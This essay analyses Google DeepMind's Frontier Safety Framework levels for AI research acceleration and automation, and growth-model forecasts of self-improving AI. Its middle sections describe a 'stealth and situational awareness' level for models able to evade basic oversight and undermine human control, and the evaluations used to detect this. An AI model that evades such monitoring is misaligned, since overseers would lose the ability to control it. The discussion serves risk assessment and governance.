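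Google did not try to calculate how likely or how large these harms are, because there is no historical data. It used judgement to set its levels at points where its research suggested "a meaningful need for heightened mitigations". That is a reasonable way to start with a new kind of risk, but it doesn't produce a figure for how much acceleration is too much.

### Three levels for AI research

Google defines two critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research and one tracked capability level (TCL). A CCL marks a risk of severe harm, and a TCL marks a risk of significant but less severe harm.

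| Level | Definition | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 (CCL) | People have used the model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 (CCL) | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost | Level 4 |
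| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | The model understands its own situation, and can get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control without extra safeguards | None; Google judges whether its security is adequate |

Google expects acceleration and automation to appear together, but keeps separate levels for them because either one alone could raise some of the risks. Researchers with very good tools might double their pace while every team still needed its people. A company could also automate a team whose work had never delayed other work, and its research would go no faster.

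The security levels follow a scheme by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights. Google recommends level 2+ for its weapons, cyberattack and manipulation CCLs, with measures such as background checks and staff who look for insider threats. Level 3 adds measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own, and level 4 may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

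Google recommends a lower level of security for acceleration than for full automation, the other research level. It expects a speed-up to come from models built into a company's tools and routines, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. The theft of a model that could fully automate a research team would be more dangerous, since someone with enough chips might use it to reach far more powerful AI quickly.

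The stealth level is defined almost identically to Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which Google listed in November 2025 as an exploratory CCL. Google also had a second, higher level at the time, for a model that could undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent of that higher level, which makes it weaker in that respect, but Google now has an explicit rule for deciding whether the risk at the stealth level is acceptable. It had no such rule for the exploratory levels in November.

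*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the stealth level's definition "notably vague" and points out it is unclear which tests would show whether a model had reached it.

### What counts as evidence

In November 2025, Google used METR's RE-Bench to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached either research CCL. It ran five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that needed internet access, and for most of them counted the best of 16 two-hour attempts. Counting the best attempt favors a high score, but the model still scored substantially below the alert threshold, which Google sets below each CCL as a warning.

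Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level. It argued against acceleration indirectly, reasoning that a model that does poorly on a narrow set of research tasks is unlikely to speed up the much broader work of a laboratory. This argument works only while scores are low, because a high score would not show that research had become faster. Argon completed about half of its runs on Google's newer internal benchmark, so Google can no longer rule out a speed-up by pointing to poor test results.

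The framework lets Google use its own pace of progress as evidence. When Google tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, it has to assume that attackers will work harder to draw out the model's abilities than its testers did. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. Google reasons that if Gemini has not sped up Google's research, it probably would not do much more for anyone else. This is plausible, but effort is not the only thing that matters. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that some laboratories may get more from AI than others, and such a laboratory might also get more from Gemini than Google does.

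Google's main assessment may also come too early to detect acceleration, because it takes place before a new model's first public release. A model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up research, and few researchers will have used it for long by then. Any effect on finished models could take months to appear. Alert thresholds are meant to give earlier warning.

Later versions of a model need another full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Research could speed up without any new model, as staff learn to build agents into their work. No release would then trigger a full assessment, though Google could still notice the change because it monitors its models after release and may test them more often when progress is fast.

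### How Argon compares with the levels

The two findings in Google's Argon safety report imply that Argon has reached neither research CCL. AI progress cannot have accelerated substantially without significant end-to-end acceleration. The inference about automation is less direct, because people could remain involved in AI research as a whole even if a model could replace one team. But agents that fail half of Google's engineering tasks and need human review for every change probably can't do everything a research team does.

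The findings do not show how close Argon is to either level. A model could be above an alert threshold while research continued at its usual pace.

They also have no bearing on the stealth level, since a model could be good at evading oversight without helping with research. Gemini 3 Pro was far from the stealth level in November 2025, when it solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth. Google assesses Argon against the stealth level separately, and then devotes about ten pages to assessing the overall risk of losing control. The framework requires this kind of assessment once a model has reached the stealth level, but Google can also do one earlier, so the assessment does not prove that Argon has reached that level.

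Argon's results on biological weapons and cyberattacks depend on different levels and tests from those for AI research. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but its research score was well below the threshold for AI research. Google held back Argon's general release while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons, but this doesn't show that the model had sped up research.

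### What would change at Google

If a model reached either research CCL, Google would have to prepare safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards could include monitoring, audits, limits on what the model can access, and further training to make it behave as intended. What Google calls "the appropriate governance function" would then have to approve the model's release.

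The same approval would apply to high-risk uses inside Google. The weapons and cyberattack levels have no such requirement because Google thinks its ordinary controls on staff are enough for those risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities can be dangerous too. Agents that control computing power and choose experiments for the next Gemini models, as Kavukcuoglu described in November, would be an obvious case for this review.

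The framework exempts further development from the approval. Suppose Google found that its research had doubled in speed, then wrote a convincing safety case, improved its security and released the model. It would have complied fully with the framework, and the next model would still arrive in half the usual time. The rules could slow research only indirectly, for example if Google could not make a safety case for its research agents and had to restrict them. They protect people better against theft and sabotage than against progress too fast for oversight to keep up with.

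Google can also accept less than the recommended security if its protection matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google argues that strong security at one company does little good if rivals leave equally capable models exposed. That is a fair point about theft, but it also means Google could justify weak security by pointing to other companies that do no better.

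Reaching an alert threshold has milder consequences. Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response. If it decides the CCL is still distant and the risk is acceptable, that response may include moving the threshold. Moving it makes sense when a test has become too easy, but it also lets Google delay stronger measures on its own judgement.

Google would not necessarily have to tell a government about the finding either. It aims to share information with authorities when a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but this provision would not apply if Google judged that its safeguards had dealt with the risk.

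According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, when the evidence is unclear, Google can record that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a CCL, and then add safeguards as needed. It did this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's weapons capabilities, before further analysis showed that the model was below the level. The same finding would be appropriate if a capability index showed signs of a substantial speed-up but did not confirm one.

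### Anthropic's numerical threshold

Other companies also treat automated AI research as a danger. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the three policies that already existed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which covered automated AI research.

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company meets its threshold if it observes or expects a twofold speed-up that AI plausibly caused. Cotra, relying on METR's estimate, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold, although the company's share-offering filing said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

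Whether Cotra is right depends partly on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its average pace before October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Suppose Anthropic's index had risen by an average of 1.3 points a month before then, but by 1.6 a month in its fastest stretch. A recent pace of 2.4 would be about 1.8 times the average but only 1.5 times the fastest. The result would then depend on how long a fast stretch must last to count as sustained.

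The word "expects", by contrast, makes the threshold easier to meet, because a forecast can meet it before the data do. A company that says it may imminently meet such a threshold is already close to expecting the required pace. The condition on cause is also fairly easy to satisfy, because AI only has to be a plausible cause. Requiring proof would be a mistake, because METR and others have found it hard to separate AI's contribution from that of computing power.

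### Google's numbers under both rules

Google's capability index normally rises by 0.1 points a month, and Argon scored about 0.4 points above the trend. The most worrying interpretation is that the whole gap came from faster research. If that research had been faster for n months, its pace compared with the old one would be:

pace = 1 + 0.4 / (0.1 × n)

| Months of faster research | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
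|---|---|
| 12 | 1.33 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 6 | 1.67 times |
| 4 | 2 times |

Google would therefore reach Anthropic's factor of two only if the entire gap had opened within about four months. Four months is a short period to compare with a sustained rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, released shortly before Argon, was on the trend line. Epoch AI's scores for Google's larger models do not show a doubling either. On the published figures, Google would not meet Anthropic's condition on pace. The condition on cause would be harder to judge, because Google has given two different explanations of Argon's extra points.

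Google's own acceleration level is worded too loosely to give such an answer. Readers could disagree about whether a pace 1.33 times the old one for a year is "substantial", and "historical rates" could refer to different periods. The best models in the field began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, so Google's steady pace since late 2024 is unremarkable compared with the past two years but might look fast compared with 2023.

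A baseline that moves forward each year could also hide a gradual change. If research became 20% faster every year, each annual comparison would show only a modest rise, but after four years research would be more than twice as fast as at the start (1.2⁴ is about 2.07). Anthropic's baseline avoids this because it stays fixed at the period before AI contributed much.

The automation level is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A model could meet the first reading by replacing one small group that does routine work, but to meet the second it would effectively have to automate the whole laboratory. Autonomous agents produced only 11.9% of Google's pull requests in September, so Argon is probably below the level on both readings, but the difference will matter as agents improve.

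Whether agents reach the level also depends on cost. Suppose a team costs $5 million a year and agents could do all its work for $20 million. The agents would not meet the definition, but they would if the cost of running them fell to $5 million, even if they could do nothing new. Including cost makes sense for judging whether Google would replace the team, but a government or a wealthy thief might pay the higher price much sooner.

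### Who would make the decision

Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". The GovAI commentary criticises the framework for not specifying who makes each decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed", whereas Anthropic has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

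The vague wording may also matter legally. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act. Google does not appear to have done this, according to the same commentary, so its framework probably has to meet those obligations as well as serve as company policy. Because the framework does not define "substantial" acceleration numerically, a regulator would find it hard to show that Google had misjudged it.

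A numerical threshold alone would still leave Google some discretion. METR's range of estimates for Anthropic, for example, is wide enough to put Anthropic on either side of its own threshold. Google could reduce its discretion further if, before testing its next model, it published the index, baseline period and factor it will use.

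## What does the finding mean for forecasts of self-improving AI?

Google's finding is only weak evidence against forecasts that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Those forecasts are mostly about what happens once AI does nearly all of the research, but people at Google still do much of it. The finding is stronger evidence against the idea that the speed-up at Anthropic has already spread to every leading laboratory.

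### When AI help compounds

AI help compounds if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Better AI can do more research, but the easy ideas run out, so each further improvement also takes more work. Economists have a standard model of growth that includes both effects:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much a laboratory can get out of a fixed amount of computing power.
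- S is research effort.
- λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes A grow 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6). λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was (2^−0.5).
- c is a constant.

While people do the research, S grows only as fast as a laboratory can hire. If AI did all of it, and software twice as good supplied twice the effort, perhaps because the same chips could run twice as many agents, S would grow in proportion to A. Each doubling of A would then multiply the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth would accelerate only if λ were greater than β.

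The table shows both sides of it, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | 7% faster | 7% slower |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| Time for all ten | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

When β is 0.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 15 years. Something would stop the process long before that, but this runaway growth is what people call an intelligence explosion. It can start very slowly. In this example, a thousandfold improvement takes 7.5 years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. A sudden explosion needs a wider gap between λ and β. If λ were 0.9 and β 0.5, all the doublings would fit into about four years.

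A fixed supply of chips makes compounding harder, because research also needs experiments, which use computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula gives researchers' work an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If S uses those exponents and the number of chips stays the same, doubling A multiplies research effort by only 1.46 (2^0.55). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A then makes growth 11% slower instead of 7% faster, since 0.6 × 0.55 − 0.5 is −0.17. A laboratory that can test its ideas on small models would lose less growth.

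If chips double every year, growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding or dying away. In the same example, that rate is about 1.6 doublings of A a year. With only human researchers, and staff growing by about 40% a year, it would be about 0.9. Fully automated research could therefore produce a steeper but still steady trend.

### What a steady trend can reveal

Google's index has risen in a straight line. Such indexes rise with the logarithm of computing power, and better software has much the same effect as more computing power. So if training compute is also growing steadily, a straight line roughly means that A is growing at a constant rate.

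That is not enough to work out λ or β. Suppose A doubles every year and λ is 0.6. To keep up that pace, research effort has to grow by 78% a year if β is 0.5, and by 125% a year if β is 0.7. Both cases produce the same straight line. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know how fast Google's research effort had grown, including the part that AI supplied.

The degree of automation is also unknown. If AI supplies a share f of the effort and people supply the rest, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(fλ−β). Compounding starts only when f exceeds β/λ, which is 83% if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. A laboratory where AI does half of the research would be well below that threshold. Its trend could look the same as in a laboratory where AI help will never compound, and the two trends would diverge only after AI had taken over most of the remaining work.

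Google's index could miss compounding that had already begun. If AI had done all of Google's research since late 2024, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the pace would have risen by only about 15% in two years, and the index could easily miss even a 20% speed-up. With λ at 0.9, the pace would have almost doubled, and the index would have shown it. So the finding rules out nearly full automation combined with very strong returns, but few people thought AI was doing nearly all the research in 2024.

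A speed-up can also happen without compounding. If a new tool doubles research effort once, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, growth jumps to 1.52 times its old rate and then falls back as the easier ideas run out. The software ends up 2.3 times as good as it would have been, but it improves no faster than before. On an index, this would look like a one-time rise followed by a line parallel to the old one. Argon's 0.4-point lead over the trend could be such a rise or the start of a larger gain. If later models of similar size stay about 0.4 points above the old line, the rise was a one-time gain, whereas the gap will widen if AI help is compounding.

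### When self-improvement might begin

Most of the researchers whom Gladstone AI interviewed for its October report expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months, or between January and October 2027. They also said it could begin sooner if governments did not intervene, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

The forecast rests on the judgement of people who do this work and have seen models that the public has not. Their knowledge is valuable, but insiders can be wrong about their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial were. The forecast would be very bold if by RSI the interviewees meant full RSI, which Anthropic describes as AI systems completely building their own successors.

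Researchers were more divided in another set of interviews, described in the newsletter The Attack Surface. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers. The interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would build on each other and lead to runaway progress. In the growth model, that depends on whether fλ is greater than β.

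Google's finding hardly counts against the Gladstone forecast, because it covers a time before the forecast period begins. It is slightly stronger evidence against the forecast if the interviewees meant full recursive self-improvement, since Argon still failed about half of its runs on Google's engineering tasks in October. The interviewees could reply that a year is long enough for several new models to come out, and that success rates on such tasks have been rising fast.

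### Extending Anthropic's trend

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, and in a November post Cotra asked what would happen if that acceleration compounded. This "naive extrapolation", as Cotra calls it, leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years.

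A simple calculation shows how an extrapolation can give such an early date. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about two years at its old pace. If every such block of progress doubled the pace again, the next block would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. All the blocks after October 2026 would take one year in total.

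The weak point is the assumption that the pace will keep doubling. METR's estimate compares two periods, so it shows only one increase, and a one-off boost could produce the same result for a while. But Cotra has a good argument that this is more than a one-off boost. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace. In the growth model with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, if A used to double once a year and now doubles twice, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output has to rise by about 78% every year. If that factor stops rising, progress will slow again.

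Some evidence suggests that AI's part is still growing. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate, and it could slow down everything else.

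METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Forecasters have also recently underestimated the speed of progress. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Google's finding is evidence against extending Cotra's extrapolation to the whole industry. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic, and a single company would be enough to start an explosion. Cotra could also answer that Google is some months behind, in which case its research should speed up during 2027.

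Powerful AI may not be far away even if progress does not accelerate. In the spring, Todd thought that existing trends would probably lead to something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion in three to four years without acceleration, and in one to two years with it. If Google's trend stays steady, it will fit the slower forecast, which puts these developments at about 2030.

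### Mathematics as a guide to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, shortened his forecast in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

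Part of Patel's case rests on evidence from inside the companies. Patel cites METR's assessment, Anthropic's figure for Claude, and a roughly sevenfold rise over the summer in the use of coding agents by OpenAI's heaviest users. Google's finding weakens this part of the case because it shows that heavy use of AI at a leading laboratory does not always produce a visible speed-up. Patel could answer that much of the increase in use is too recent to have affected released models.

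Most of the case rests on mathematics. In 2024, AI could solve almost no problems from high-school competitions, but in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, because an AI company mostly wants a method that works, while mathematicians want to understand their subject.

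Patel also argues that AI research contains many overlooked ideas that a persistent AI with broad knowledge of the field could find. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already seen the value of its central component, attention.

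This is a serious argument, but it depends on how easily AI can check its ideas. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method takes expensive runs, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Agents did badly in Epoch AI's test of complete research projects even when they had a numerical target. Patel could fairly reply that AI was also bad at mathematics until very recently.

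Google's finding has little bearing on the argument from mathematics, because we would expect no speedup in research by October 2026 even if AI were about to become good at it.

Some readers objected that they used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed. He thinks it is wrong to expect a model like GPT-6 to automate all office work, because such models lack basic learning abilities. But he forecasts that AI research will be automated first, so slow change in an ordinary office is weak evidence against his forecast.

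### Feedback without more chips

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his estimate as around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, but in the discussion itself he gave 10–20% over the next three years. He thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after.

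Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself very far with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He thinks an explosion of something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace, is unlikely. In the growth model, reaching that pace depends not only on passing the tipping point but also on how much each doubling of A speeds up growth. If each doubling makes growth only 7% faster, A has to improve about ten-trillion-fold. If each doubling makes growth 32% faster, as when λ is 0.9 and β is 0.5, A has to improve only about 1,800-fold. Erdil's doubt is reasonable because nobody has measured these returns in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

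Google's finding supports Erdil's forecast only slightly, because Google has been adding chips and people still do part of the research. Its record therefore does not show what AI could do alone with a fixed number of chips. METR's result is harder for Erdil to explain. He could answer that Anthropic's researchers were working with AI and a growing number of chips, so their speed-up does not show that software progress can sustain itself.

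His forecast also gives a substantial chance of early change. If an explosion would itself bring full automation, a 20% chance over three years is almost 7 percentage points a year. That leaves 30 points for the following ten or so years to 2040, or about 3 a year. He also probably expects change sooner than he used to. When he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in April 2025, they thought artificial general intelligence was about three decades away, although that may not mean quite the same as full automation.

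Erdil's opponent in the November discussion was Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo thinks an explosion before 2029 is more than 50% likely, and that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not to come in 2027. The two agree that the gap between their estimates is not huge and that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

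An invented example illustrates how much Google's finding should change forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Suppose Google had a 60% chance of finding no significant acceleration by October 2026 if an explosion is coming before 2029, and a 90% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 50% should lower it to 40%, and someone who had put it at 20% should lower it to about 14%. Both changes are smaller than the 30-point gap between the two original estimates, and METR's result at Anthropic is a reason to raise the estimates again.
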